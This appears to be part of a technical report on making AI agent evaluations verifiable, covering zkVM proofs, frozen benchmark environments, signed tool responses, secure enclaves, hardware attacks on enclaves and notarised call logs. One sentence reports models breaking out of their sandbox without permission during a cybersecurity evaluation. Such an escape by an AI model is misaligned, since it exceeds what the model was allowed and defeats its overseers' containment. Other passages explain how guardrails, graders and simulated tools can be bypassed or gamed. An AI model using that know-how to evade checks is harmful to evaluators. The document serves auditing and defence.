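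A database works in a similar way, with one leaf per row. Suppose the agent books a parcel in a frozen copy of the courier's system, and the tool runs `UPDATE shipments SET status = 'booked' WHERE id = 8812`. The verifier checks the old row against S_t, changes its status and computes the new root. If the database also keeps an index of shipments by status, the tool has to remove shipment 8812 from the "open" list and add it to the "booked" list, so one update changes three leaves. If the command uses `WHERE customer = 'Rossi'` instead, the developer also has to prove that it found every shipment for Rossi. It can do this by showing all of Rossi's entries in an index sorted by customer, along with the entries just before and after them.

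State roots could also simplify grading. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the grader compares the final database with a correct one. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs seven agent benchmarks in the same way, obtains the correct database by replaying a reference solution from the same starting state. With state roots, the grader would compare two 32-byte values instead of two databases. But the roots match only if the databases are identical, even in irrelevant details such as the time of a booking or a randomly chosen booking number, so the test has to fix these values as well. The roots also have to form an unbroken chain from the first turn to the last.

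### Rerunning a command

A shell command such as `pytest`, which runs a software project's tests, can read thousands of files and start dozens of programs. The verifier can't check such a command by following a path, but it can rerun the command, or the developer can supply a proof that the command ran correctly.

To rerun a task, the auditor starts from the same files, runs the commands from the trace in order and checks that every output and the final state root match. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, because the trace contains the commands. Rerunning takes roughly as much computing time as the commands took originally, and the auditor has to see the commands and files.

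The auditor can save time by rerunning a random sample of tasks, chosen after the developer has committed to all the traces. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), which proposes certificates for AI agents, derives a bound for this kind of check when a verifier repeats a model's outputs. If n random checks all succeed, then with confidence 1 − α the share of forged cases is at most 1 − α^(1/n). If we apply this bound to whole tasks, ten matching reruns show with 95% confidence only that the developer forged no more than 26% of all the tasks. To bring this below 5%, the auditor has to rerun 59 tasks, and at that point it might as well rerun all 100.

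### Proving a command with a zkVM

The alternative is a zkVM. *SoK*, a survey of these systems by Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes them in three layers. The first defines the instructions of a simple processor. The second records the program's run as a table in which each step must follow from earlier ones. The third turns the table into a proof. ZKsync's Airbender, for example, cuts a run into pieces of about 4 million cycles (a cycle is roughly one instruction), proves each piece on a graphics card and joins the proofs into one or a few. Developers state proving speed in cycles per second.

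The figures below all come from the developers themselves. ZKsync measured the first three systems in 2025 with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Axiom, which develops OpenVM, used CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Its results appear in Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (January 2026) and *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (April 2026).

| zkVM | Hardware | Cycles proved per second |
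|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | One Nvidia H100 | 1.1 million before joining |
| SP1 Turbo | One Nvidia H100 | 3.45 million before joining |
| Airbender | One Nvidia H100 | 21.8 million before joining, 8.5 million after |
| OpenVM 2.0, January 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 cards | 139 million |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, April 2026 | One RTX 5090 card | 19.4 million |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, April 2026 | 64 RTX 5090 cards | 964 million |

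Proving is slower without a graphics card. a16z crypto's *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown* reports over 1.5 million cycles per second on a 32-core processor.

Suppose a project's test suite runs for 10 seconds on one core at 3 billion instructions per second, and each instruction takes one cycle in the zkVM. The run would take 30 billion cycles. At the speed of OpenVM 2.0 Beta, proving it would take about 26 minutes on one card, or 31 seconds on 64 cards. Boundless, a marketplace for proofs, reports a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles, so the proof would cost $1.20. If the agent runs the suite ten times in each of 100 tasks, the proofs would cost $1,200. Rerunning the suite all 1,000 times would take one core under three hours.

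The real price would probably be much higher, because a zkVM typically runs one program compiled for its own processor design, without Linux, while a test suite usually needs an interpreter, a file system and several processes at once. The developer could run an emulator of an ordinary computer inside the zkVM. If the emulator needs 50 cycles for each original instruction, one run of the suite costs $60 and takes 21 hours on one card.

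Some programs don't yet run on the zkVMs in the table. a16z crypto notes that programs written in Go don't compile for the 32-bit processor design that many zkVMs use. Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (July 2026) announces a 64-bit version of OpenVM that is about 1.7 times as fast on blocks of Ethereum transactions, but advises against using it in production.

A flaw in the zkVM's rules could also let a developer prove an output that the command never produced. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* says that the company and two partners have formally verified the rules for all the processor's instructions. It also points out that other zkVMs rely on mathematical assumptions that researchers have disproved in their most general form. Succinct sells a competing product, but the warning matters to an auditor deciding which proofs to accept.

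A zkVM proves what a program computed, but not how long it took on real hardware. *OWE-Bench* grades some tasks by execution time and others by instruction count. A proof could support a score based on instruction count, but a trusted party has to run the program to measure its execution time.

For sandbox commands, rerunning them is better if the auditor is allowed to see the files. A zkVM makes sense for short programs that use secret data, such as a grading script with hidden answers, or for results that many people want to check without a copy of the environment.

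Both methods can work correctly and still confirm a wrong grade. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the grading programs for 267 tasks from well-known agent benchmarks and removed 45 because of defects, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

### What a container image does not fix

Benchmarks often distribute their sandboxes as container images, which package a program with the files and libraries it needs. The image's digest is a hash that covers all these files, so publishing the digest commits the benchmark to its starting files. A tag such as "latest" doesn't do this, because the image's maintainer can attach the same tag to a new version.

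Even with the right digest, two runs of the same commands can produce different results:

- The clock differs. The invoice program may print today's date, and security certificates expire.
- The network differs. A program that contacts an outside server gets whatever that server returns on the day.
- Downloads differ. If a command installs the newest version of a library, the auditor may get a later version than the agent did.
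- Scheduling differs. When several threads run at once, the operating system decides their order, and a badly written test may pass only in one order.
- Random numbers and hardware differ. Programs get random seeds from the operating system, and calculations on graphics cards can round differently.

The harness can fix most of these by setting the clock to a registered time, blocking the network, supplying random seeds from the registration and running programs on a single thread, though a single thread makes large programs much slower. The registration should also fix the memory and the type of machine, since a command can time out on a slow machine. *OWE-Bench* disables all network access except search and page fetching over its snapshot, and agents can't download packages, code, data or models.

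Repeatable grading seems achievable for many tasks. Yin and colleagues reran every grader on the same solution from the same starting state and got the same decision on all 222 tasks they kept. This tested only the graders, though, and the commands an agent runs over several hours are harder to repeat exactly.

A hash of a tool's description fixes even less than a container digest. Zhou proposes a single hash covering all of an agent's tools. It covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the name, version and description of the interface for closed tools such as the courier's API. The courier could therefore change how it calculates prices without changing the hash.

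### How benchmarks freeze their environments

Agent benchmarks already fix much of this data in advance, mainly to make scores comparable. WebArena runs its own copies of sites such as an online shop and a forum. τ-bench uses databases and tools that always give the same result. SWE-bench, in which agents repair software, specifies a particular version of each project in the version-control system Git. Git identifies each version by a hash that covers all of the project's files, so SWE-bench in effect publishes a commitment to the source code. However, the hash function is an older one for which researchers have found collisions, and the hash doesn't cover the libraries installed around the code.

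Web search benchmarks usually identify a snapshot by its date or number of documents, as *OWE-Bench* and *CORE* do. Publishing a root for the whole environment before a test doesn't seem to be common. This would be easy to add for public snapshots, because anyone with the files could compute the root and compare it with the published one.

Other benchmarks use the live web and record what it returns. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for searches that start from images, logs the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. It argues that changes in the web add noise to the search without invalidating the questions. *LongSearchEval* (2026) saves excerpts from the pages and warns that the pages may later change, disappear or become blocked. Such records help honest researchers compare runs, but a verified evaluation would still need TLS attestation for each recorded response.

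Freezing also changes which questions a benchmark can include. Chen and colleagues started with the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp and kept 830. They dropped 124 because a model didn't find usable evidence on the web and 137 because they couldn't save at least one page that the answer depended on. Human checkers removed another 175. The remaining questions may therefore rely more on pages that are easy to find and copy.

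Copying an interactive site is harder still. *WebAnything* (2026), which builds offline copies of real websites, tried to compare 12 of its saved pages with the current originals. Four originals blocked the request and four showed a login or landing page, so only four gave a usable reference. Three of those displayed properly on both sides. In the fourth, a weather page, a copy made with another system failed because it still depended on an outside API.

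### Scores on frozen and live pages

A model can score very differently on a snapshot than on the live web. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models with the same harness on two research tests, once with live access and once with saved copies of the tests' official reference pages.

| Test | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
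| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four models scored 7 to 38 points higher on saved pages than on the live web. On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to keep out bots, and the search tools returned pages full of advertising that used up the models' token budget. Qwen3 read 126,900 tokens per task on the live web but 16,900 on the saved pages.

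Zhu and colleagues warn that these gaps don't measure the effect of a changing web alone. Their snapshot contained pages they already knew were relevant and had checked by hand, so the model had less to search through. An auditor who builds a snapshot this way will probably overestimate how well the agent works in practice. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by searching the web for parts of each question and adding the wrong but similar documents they find, about 76 per question.

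Old pages may be easier for other reasons. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compared pages that researchers had saved in the early 2010s with the versions online in November 2025. It used only pages on which the value to extract, such as a name or a price, had not changed. With GPT-4o, methods that work from a page's code were on average about 15% less accurate on the current versions. Modern pages are presumably more complicated, so a test on old pages can overstate what an agent can do today.

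Training results also suggest that live access matters. According to *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), research agents trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than agents of the same size trained on the live web. This evidence is weaker because the agents came from different teams and differed in other ways.

Freezing the pages makes a test less realistic, which matters little when testing whether an agent can plan a task or write correct code, but defeats much of the purpose of testing whether it can cope with broken links, login pages and changing prices. A closed environment also protects other people's systems. In July 2026, models broke out of their sandbox without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation.

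### Tools simulated by a language model

When a snapshot doesn't contain an answer, a language model can generate a plausible one. StableToolBench, a benchmark of API calls, stores earlier responses and uses a model to simulate the API when no stored response exists. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) simulate almost everything in tests of a shopping and payments assistant. One model simulates the user and others simulate the tools. After each tool call, another model works out what a real database would now contain, and a judge compares the final result with the expected one.

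This saves a lot of programming. Chuang and colleagues point to AppWorld, a benchmark with conventional simulated apps, whose makers wrote about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 tests over 14 months. In Chuang and colleagues' own benchmark, the simulated tools produced unsupported information in 1.33% of runs, according to a judge model that agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. The rate of unsupported information rose when they removed facts from the descriptions given to the simulators.

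However, in a verified evaluation, somebody also has to prove the simulator's inference, because the simulator is another model. The response is r_t = G(V, q_t, s_t, ρ′_t), where V is the simulator's weights and ρ′_t is its randomness. The developer has to commit to V and take ρ′_t from the beacon so that it can't repeat the simulation until the tool gives a helpful answer. In the design of Chuang and colleagues, a task with 20 tool calls would need 40 additional model outputs for the responses and database updates, plus the judge's verdict. If another company runs the simulator behind an API, the developer doesn't have the weights and can't prove the inference. It would have to attest the API's response over TLS, which a frozen environment was supposed to make unnecessary.

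The auditor could rerun an open simulator model, but the same input doesn't always give the same output. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the least repeatable varied 5.8 times as much as the most repeatable.

An agent can also influence a simulated tool in a way that wouldn't work with a real database. Chuang and colleagues count a response as unsupported only if it follows neither from the facts of the scenario nor from the agent's request. Suppose the agent asks the simulated courier to "confirm the agreed express price of 9.80 euros", although the real price is 24.60. If the simulator confirms 9.80, its response follows from the request, so the judge might not flag it. A price table and a short program would return 24.60 every time, and the auditor could rerun them to check.

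### Keeping the snapshot secret and up to date

A snapshot that is public for long enough can end up in training data, and the model may then remember the answer and need no tools. The auditor can prevent this by publishing only the root R at first and handing over the pages, like the tasks, after the developer has registered the model. The developer then can't train the registered model on the pages, and the auditor can't change a page after publishing R to make the test easier or harder.

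This works fully only once for each developer, because the developer then has the pages. The auditor could instead keep the snapshot on its own server and send only the pages that the agent requests. The auditor would then see every query, which some developers may not accept, and would have to keep the server online throughout the test.

Snapshots also become outdated. The training data of a 2026 model covers events that are missing from the Wikipedia of November 2023, so the model and the snapshot may give different answers to a question about "the current president" of a country. Questions whose answers may change over time should name a date, as they do in *VistaHop*. New snapshots solve the problem more thoroughly, but they take a lot of work to make, and scores from different snapshots are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues needed 14 student annotators and more than 400 hours to check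 the evidence for their questions.

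## Can signed responses or secure hardware replace the cryptography?

If the courier signed its live quotes, anyone could check them without a notary or a snapshot, so an auditor would have far fewer doubts about them.

### Servers that sign what they send

Two designs let a web server do this. TLS-N, which researchers at ETH Zurich proposed in 2018, builds signing into TLS. The server keeps a running hash of the records it sends and receives, in order. When the client asks for evidence, the server signs the hash with the private key behind its certificate, so the auditor can check the signature with the same certificate that browsers already use. The server also hashes the data in small chunks, each with its own random string, so the developer can hide the chunk containing the API key and show the rest.

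HTTP message signatures leave TLS as it is. The IETF, which sets internet standards, published them in 2024 as RFC 9421. The courier's server writes a short text listing the parts of the message it vouches for, signs the text and sends the signature in a header. For a price quote, the list should contain:

- the Content-Digest header, which holds a hash of the response body,
- the method, address and digest of the request that the quote answers,
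- the time of signing and a nonce, which the client can ask for.

The signature protects only what is on the list. If the courier leaves out the digest, the developer can replace the whole price table without invalidating the signature. If it leaves out the request, the developer may be able to pass off the quote for a 12-kilogram parcel as one for a 21-kilogram parcel. The auditor therefore has to check the list as well as the signature.

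Few public websites sign their pages, probably because they would gain little from it. Visitors already trust the TLS connection, so a signature would mainly help those who want to prove to somebody else what the site showed, including a wrong price. The site would also have to guard another key. Many sites deliver their pages through networks of servers that store, compress and rewrite them, which can break a signature. TLS-N also needs new TLS software at both ends of the connection.

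Email is an exception, because mail providers sign outgoing messages to make forged senders easier to detect. According to the Zero Knowledge Podcast, the payment service Peer, then called ZKP2P, originally used proofs about these signed emails to show that somebody had paid through Venmo.

### When the auditor runs the tool

The auditor can't make the bank or the courier sign anything, but it can run the tool itself and sign the responses. Suppose it puts the frozen price table and the small quoting program on its own server. When the agent starts a task, the server issues a nonce n. It then answers the call at turn t with the response r_t and the signature

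σ_t = Sign(k, n ∥ t ∥ Hash(q_t) ∥ Hash(r_t) ∥ σ_{t−1}),

where k is the auditor's private key and q_t is the request. The nonce ties the response to one attempt at one task, so the developer can't reuse an old quote. The previous signature fixes the order of the calls, so the harness can't swap two responses or drop one from the middle. The server also knows how many nonces it has issued, which tells the auditor how many attempts the developer abandoned.

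Signing adds very little computation or data. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, and an ordinary processor can make thousands per second. The 1,900 responses of the invoice test would need about 122 KB of signatures, whereas attesting only 200 of them in TLSNotary's MPC mode would take about 6 GB of traffic.

The same server can fetch live data. It opens an ordinary HTTPS connection to the bank, reads the page, passes it to the agent and signs it. The auditor doesn't need TLS attestation because it received the page directly from the bank. The auditor can query the courier in the same way, using a key to its own account.

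The developer still has to prove that q_t is the request the model wrote and that the agent had no other route to the internet. Outsiders have to trust the auditor, as they would a notary. The auditor could also make the model fail by serving a garbled page, but the auditor would have signed that page, so the developer could show it to others.

### An enclave as the client

If the verifiers don't trust a single auditor, a program in a secure enclave can fetch the data instead. Town Crier did this in 2016 to supply smart contracts with data from websites, using Intel's SGX enclaves. Fan Zhang led the work, as he later did for DECO. For the courier's quote, a system of this kind would work as follows:

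1. The host starts the enclave, and the chip hashes the program it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program creates a key pair. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key, and the auditor checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
3. The developer encrypts its API key so that only the program can read it.
4. The program opens a TLS connection to the courier, checks the certificate, sends the request and reads the response.
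5. The program signs the server's name, the request without the API key, the response and the time.

The host carries the encrypted packets and can drop them, but it can't read or change them because the session keys stay in the enclave. Town Crier needs no joint computation or zero-knowledge proof, so it took about 0.6 seconds, compared with about 13 for DECO. Grigor and colleagues also use a measured relay in an enclave for some of their evidence.

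Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that a chip's signed measurement is useful evidence only if each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, and the developers publish source code from which anyone can rebuild exactly the same program. Without such a rebuild, the auditor knows only that some fixed program ran. The lowest layers, such as the processor's own firmware, are closed, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer for those.

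The measurement doesn't cover data that arrives after startup, so the program has to hash that data and put the hash in a field of the statement reserved for this purpose. Similarly, Sokolov warns that a statement about how a machine started doesn't identify the model version unless the software also measures the model's weights, which not all current systems do.

### Putting the whole test into an enclave

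Enclaves can run computations as well as fetch data. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, presents them as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs for computations on confidential data. If the model, harness, tools and grader all ran inside one enclave, a single attestation could cover the whole trace.

*Attestable Audits* works this out for fixed datasets. It assumes that the model provider won't share its weights, that the auditor shares its test only with regulators, and that somebody else owns the machine. The test goes like this:

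1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset.
2. If the model is too large, the provider loads it into an enclave that quantizes it, meaning that it stores the weights with fewer digits. The enclave signs the hashes of both versions and returns the smaller one encrypted.
3. A fresh enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes a signed statement of the image and the public key.
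4. The provider and the auditor each check this statement. The provider then sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted code and data.
5. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, so that neither can tamper with the rest of the program. The audit code outputs a single overall result.
6. The enclave publishes the result in a public log, along with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, code and data, and then shuts down.

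Users can later talk to the model in another enclave, which checks that the model's weights match the audited ones. Each answer comes with a statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

According to the description, the statement in step 6 also covers the result, but the published pseudocode signs only the hashes. A developer who followed the pseudocode could put a different score next to a valid statement. The fix is to add the result to the signed data, as the pseudocode for user conversations already does.

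The prototype runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These have no graphics card, so the prototype quantizes the weights to 4 bits and runs the model on an ordinary processor. The test used 500 prompts each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; XSum, a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic answers.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
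|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Graphics card, full-size weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduces speed by only about 10%, but it costs 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without an enclave because it needs a larger machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics card. *Attestable Audits* reports 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

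If the agent in the invoice test writes 200 tokens per turn, all 100 tasks take 400,000 tokens. Generating them would take about 60 hours and cost $23 in the enclave, compared with 33 minutes and 48 cents on the graphics card. Reading long web pages would take additional time. A regulator could afford this, but tools and web sessions might time out long before such a slow model responds.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The audited model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full-size one, partly because of quantization. The enclave proves that the audited model was derived from the full-size one, but not that the two perform alike. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a provider would benefit from the lower score.

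*Attestable Audits* avoids the problem of outside data because everything the model reads is in the dataset the auditor loaded. An agent test with a frozen environment could probably use the same design if the auditor's data included the environment snapshot and the auditor's code included the harness and tools. A live exchange rate would have to come through a connection the program opens itself, as in Town Crier.

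### A commercial model on a graphics card

Newer enclaves extend to graphics cards. Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights are secret, in an enclave with an Nvidia H100. The prompts came from a part of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts before the test and assessed the decrypted answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% overhead for such hardware, which would remove most of the overhead in the table above.

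Each side also wanted to hide parts of its code from the other. They planned to allow this only if the hidden code was limited to calling approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. But Google's software for running Gemini contains its own versions of many functions, and replacing them was too much work, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't independently reproduce the operating system builds, and that Google's services sign and verify the chip's statement.

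Enclaves are meant to protect users from the cloud provider, but here Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner and the verifier of the evidence. The test still makes it much harder for the prompts to leak into training data by accident. It is less clear how well it would protect against deliberate cheating by Google. The rule for hidden code would also need to change for agents, because they can't use an outside tool without sending it a request.

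### Agents that call outside services

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed for agents that do this. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and the language model on a protected graphics card. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, calls Omega one of the more complete designs for establishing which agent sent a message and what software that agent was running.

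An agent in Omega has no direct network access. It hands each tool call to a more privileged program, the orchestrator, which checks the call against a written policy, such as one that allows only the function `market_data`. The orchestrator then forwards or blocks the call and records it in an encrypted log. Each entry includes the value of a counter that only goes up, so the host can't restore an older copy of the log undetected. In the invoice test, this would make it hard for the developer to repeat turn 14 until the courier returns a convenient price. When the agent finishes, the user receives a signed report with hashes of the model, the agent's components, the policies, the input and the result.

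Bodea and colleagues treat outside services as untrusted. Omega must measure or authenticate a tool before the agent can use it, and then assumes that the tool behaves as expected. Nobody outside the courier company can measure the courier's server, so the auditor gets a reliable log of what arrived but no assurance that the prices are right. Omega also doesn't protect against a host that blocks traffic. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the host could therefore make the agent fail by cutting off its tools, although the log should show the failed calls.

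*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts much less into the enclave. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for harmful or false content. The chip measures an open-source program containing the guardrail, and the developer then loads a private agent into that program. For each answer, the chip signs the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. Users can check that the guardrail ran, without seeing the agent's prompts.

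The experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro enclave. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25 to 38% slower. Producing the signed statement took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could also run the agent. Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer in 210 trials, and the check detected the change every time.

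They are unusually clear about what such evidence doesn't show:

- The guardrail can be wrong. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content.
- The developer can study the open-source guardrail and find ways to trick it.
- The private agent loaded later is not part of the measurement, so if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.
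- The language model (GPT-5.1) and some tools run on other companies' servers. The measured program fixes which servers it contacts and how, but the user has to decide whether to trust them.

The third point is serious for agent evaluations because many of the agents tested need a shell. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, not executable code, which would exclude such tests. The harness and the sandbox should therefore run in separate enclaves, or at least at different privilege levels, as in Omega.

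### Peer's move to an enclave

Peer first used its own notary to attest bank payments over TLS, as ZKP2P's *zkTLS* documentation describes, and then moved the job to Nitro Enclaves. Peer says the move cut the wait from about 30 seconds to under one.

TLSNotary, which develops the competing technology, objects to Peer's claim that users' privacy is "identical" in the new system. The user's login now exists for about a second in the enclave's memory, and the user has to trust Amazon's statement that nobody else can read it. TLSNotary points out that Amazon could be legally compelled to misuse its signing key and forbidden to tell anyone. It adds that Peer had not yet published the source code behind the measurement, and that Peer's own app checks the statement on the user's phone.

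TLSNotary also disputes the gain in speed, with good reason. The 30 seconds came from an older proxy system, and TLSNotary's proxy mode takes less than two seconds. Peer gave up some privacy for a gain of perhaps a second over the best current alternative.

An auditor has less to lose from such a move than Peer's users do, because the bank's exchange rates are public and the courier key can belong to a temporary account that the auditor closes after the test. The auditor can also check the enclave's statement with its own software. Who controls the machine matters more. Peer's users want protection from outsiders and from Peer, but the auditor needs protection from the developer, who may be running the enclave.

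### Attacks on the hardware

In the autumn of 2025, two teams extracted the keys used to sign Intel enclaves' statements, with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap, the September attack, worked on an older generation of the hardware, and TEE.fail, the October one, worked on the current generation. The TEE.fail team also forged a statement for a meaningless measurement, and it passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* summarises the results. It is an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on enclaves.

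Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their products to protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD plans no firmware update, and Intel didn't register the problem as a vulnerability. According to the essay, software updates can't fix the problem, so it will last as long as the affected machines do.

An enclave in the developer's own building is therefore weak evidence when the developer is the one being checked. With the extracted key, the developer could sign a statement with any score it liked without running the test. Large cloud companies guard their data centres well, so it would be hard for a stranger to attach equipment to a server there. But the chip's statement doesn't necessarily show where the chip is. Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, describes attacks that combine genuine statements from a cloud server and from a machine the attacker controls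 to make the code appear to have run in the cloud.

The three largest cloud providers differ in whether their statements identify the company that runs the machine. Microsoft's and Amazon's do. Those for Google's standard protected machines don't, but Google signs the statements for a more restricted service, which Trask and colleagues used. Intel has published a standard way for any operator to vouch for its own chips, but according to the essay, the necessary tools were not yet available. The auditor also has to consider who owns the data centre, because Google tests its own models in its own cloud, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

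The essay also describes BadAML, a 2025 attack that doesn't require physical access. The host passes manipulated configuration data to a protected machine as it starts and gains access to its memory. The defence is to include this data in the measurement and compare it with known values, though Google, for example, didn't publish these values.

Running the same test on several kinds of secure hardware makes a forged result easier to detect but a leak more likely. Suppose the auditor uses three enclaves from different manufacturers, hosted by different companies, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, there is about a 0.01% chance that all three are compromised, which would leave no honest result to contradict a forged one. The chance that at least one leaks the weights or the secret tasks is about 14%. *Attestable Audits* suggests running the audit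 on several kinds of hardware and notes the same disadvantage for secrecy.

Comparing runs is harder with agents because two honest runs can differ when the courier changes its prices or the model makes different random choices. One enclave could do the live run and record all the tool responses, and the others could replay them with the same random numbers. Sokolov points out that parallel calculations can still round differently, so the enclaves would need the same numerical software and probably similar graphics cards, which limits the choice of manufacturers.

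A developer may refuse to put its weights into anyone else's enclave, since it can't undo a leak. It could instead keep the weights on its own machines and prove the inference cryptographically, while the auditor runs only the tools, the relay and the grader in an enclave at a neutral company. Anyone who broke into that enclave could forge tool responses and see the tasks, but would not get the weights.

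## What does a notarised log of an agent's calls prove?

A developer can keep its weights on its own machines and serve the model over HTTPS, as AI companies do for their customers. Each of the agent's turns is then a web request containing the context and a response containing the model's output. A notary can attest this exchange just as it attests the courier's quote, so the log of an invoice task would consist of 20 signed model calls and the signed tool calls between them. Grigor and colleagues built VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) to do this. It needs no proof about the model's computation, and the notary's work depends on the length of the text rather than the size of the model.

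### An agent on a dishonest host

Grigor and colleagues designed VET for a problem outside evaluation. Some companies say that agents managing investments or talking to the public are independent of their makers, but developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. VET therefore treats the host, the party that runs the agent's software, as the adversary. The host can replace the model, change its inputs, and invent or hide outputs. The design assumes that the host can't break standard cryptography and gets no help from the model's provider or the companies behind the tools.

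VET aims to provide authentication, which lets a verifier check that an output came from the declared agent. Grigor and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal, host-independent autonomy, which would also prevent the host from steering the agent by delaying or suppressing messages. They concede that VET doesn't achieve this goal.

An evaluation needs more than authentication, because a text counts as authentic if at least one valid trace of the agent contains it, as an output or as the input to a tool. If the agent solves the invoice task once in 50 attempts, the correct total is authentic, because a valid trace ends with it. The definition doesn't depend on how often the agent succeeds, so the auditor still has to register the runs in advance to measure that.

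### The identity document

The verifier needs a fixed description of the agent to check outputs against. In VET this is the Agent Identity Document, which lists the model and every tool. Each entry contains the component's name and address, the method of proving its responses, and the key or other data that the verifier needs to check the proof. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

| Component | Address | Evidence | Checked with |
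|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer's model API | TLSNotary session | The notary's public key |
| Courier | The courier's API | TLSNotary session | The notary's public key |
| Exchange rates | The bank's web page | Relay in an enclave | The enclave's public key |

The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID, so an agent with a different model, tool or notary has a different ID. Anyone with the document can reconstruct the complete verification procedure. In a registered evaluation, the developer could publish the ID before the run.

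Each entry also contains the hashes of its Inject and Parse programs. For the model, Inject turns the transcript so far into an HTTP request with the right address, headers and settings, and Parse turns the HTTP response into the output text and a list of tool calls. For the courier, Inject turns the agent's call into a price request, and Parse turns the reply into the text that the model will read. The programs must be deterministic so that the verifier gets the same result when it runs them again.

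For each call, the verifier then does the following:

1. It checks the session's proof with the notary's public key and confirms that the session was with the listed domain.
2. It confirms that the request and response agree with the listed versions of Inject and Parse.
3. It accepts the claimed text only if that text matches the value extracted from the response.

The auditor must also check that the calls fit together. If the courier returned a price at turn 5, the same price must appear in the right place in the model request at turn 6. This is hard to check if the developer hides part of the request. For example, if the developer hides its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) as a trade secret, the harness could put the invoice total in the hidden part. The auditor should therefore insist on seeing everything except the API key, or require the developer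 to commit to the system prompt in advance and prove in zero knowledge that the hidden text matches it.

### Why the weakest component decides

Grigor and colleagues define a relation for each component. For a tool t, it contains all pairs (x, r) in which r is the tool's answer to x. For the model, it contains all pairs (h, (y, T)) in which the model, given the transcript h, produces the text y and the tool calls T. A proof system for one of these relations is sound against a certain class of adversaries, Adv_t for the tool or Adv_Core for the model. The composition theorem states that the proofs for all components together are sound against

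Adv_A = Adv_Core ∩ Adv_1 ∩ Adv_2 ∩ …,

the adversaries that belong to every one of these classes.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the host gets the verifier to accept an output that the agent didn't produce. The verifier has checked that the pieces form one consistent transcript, so at least one piece must be false even though its proof passed. The host must have forged that proof, which the component's soundness rules out except with negligible probability. The host's chance of forging at least one proof is at most the sum of its chances of forging each one. If each chance is one in a trillion, the total for 2,200 calls (2,000 model calls and 200 tool calls) is at most about two in a billion.

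The combined trust assumptions matter more than these tiny probabilities. In the invoice agent's document, the evidence for the model and the courier depends on a notary that doesn't collude with the developer, and the evidence for the exchange rates depends on a chip that the developer can't break. The whole log is therefore secure only if the developer can neither collude with the notary nor break the chip. A developer who extracts the enclave's signing key can forge the bank's page, even if the evidence for the model is strong. Using the same honest notary for all three components would remove the dependence on the chip.

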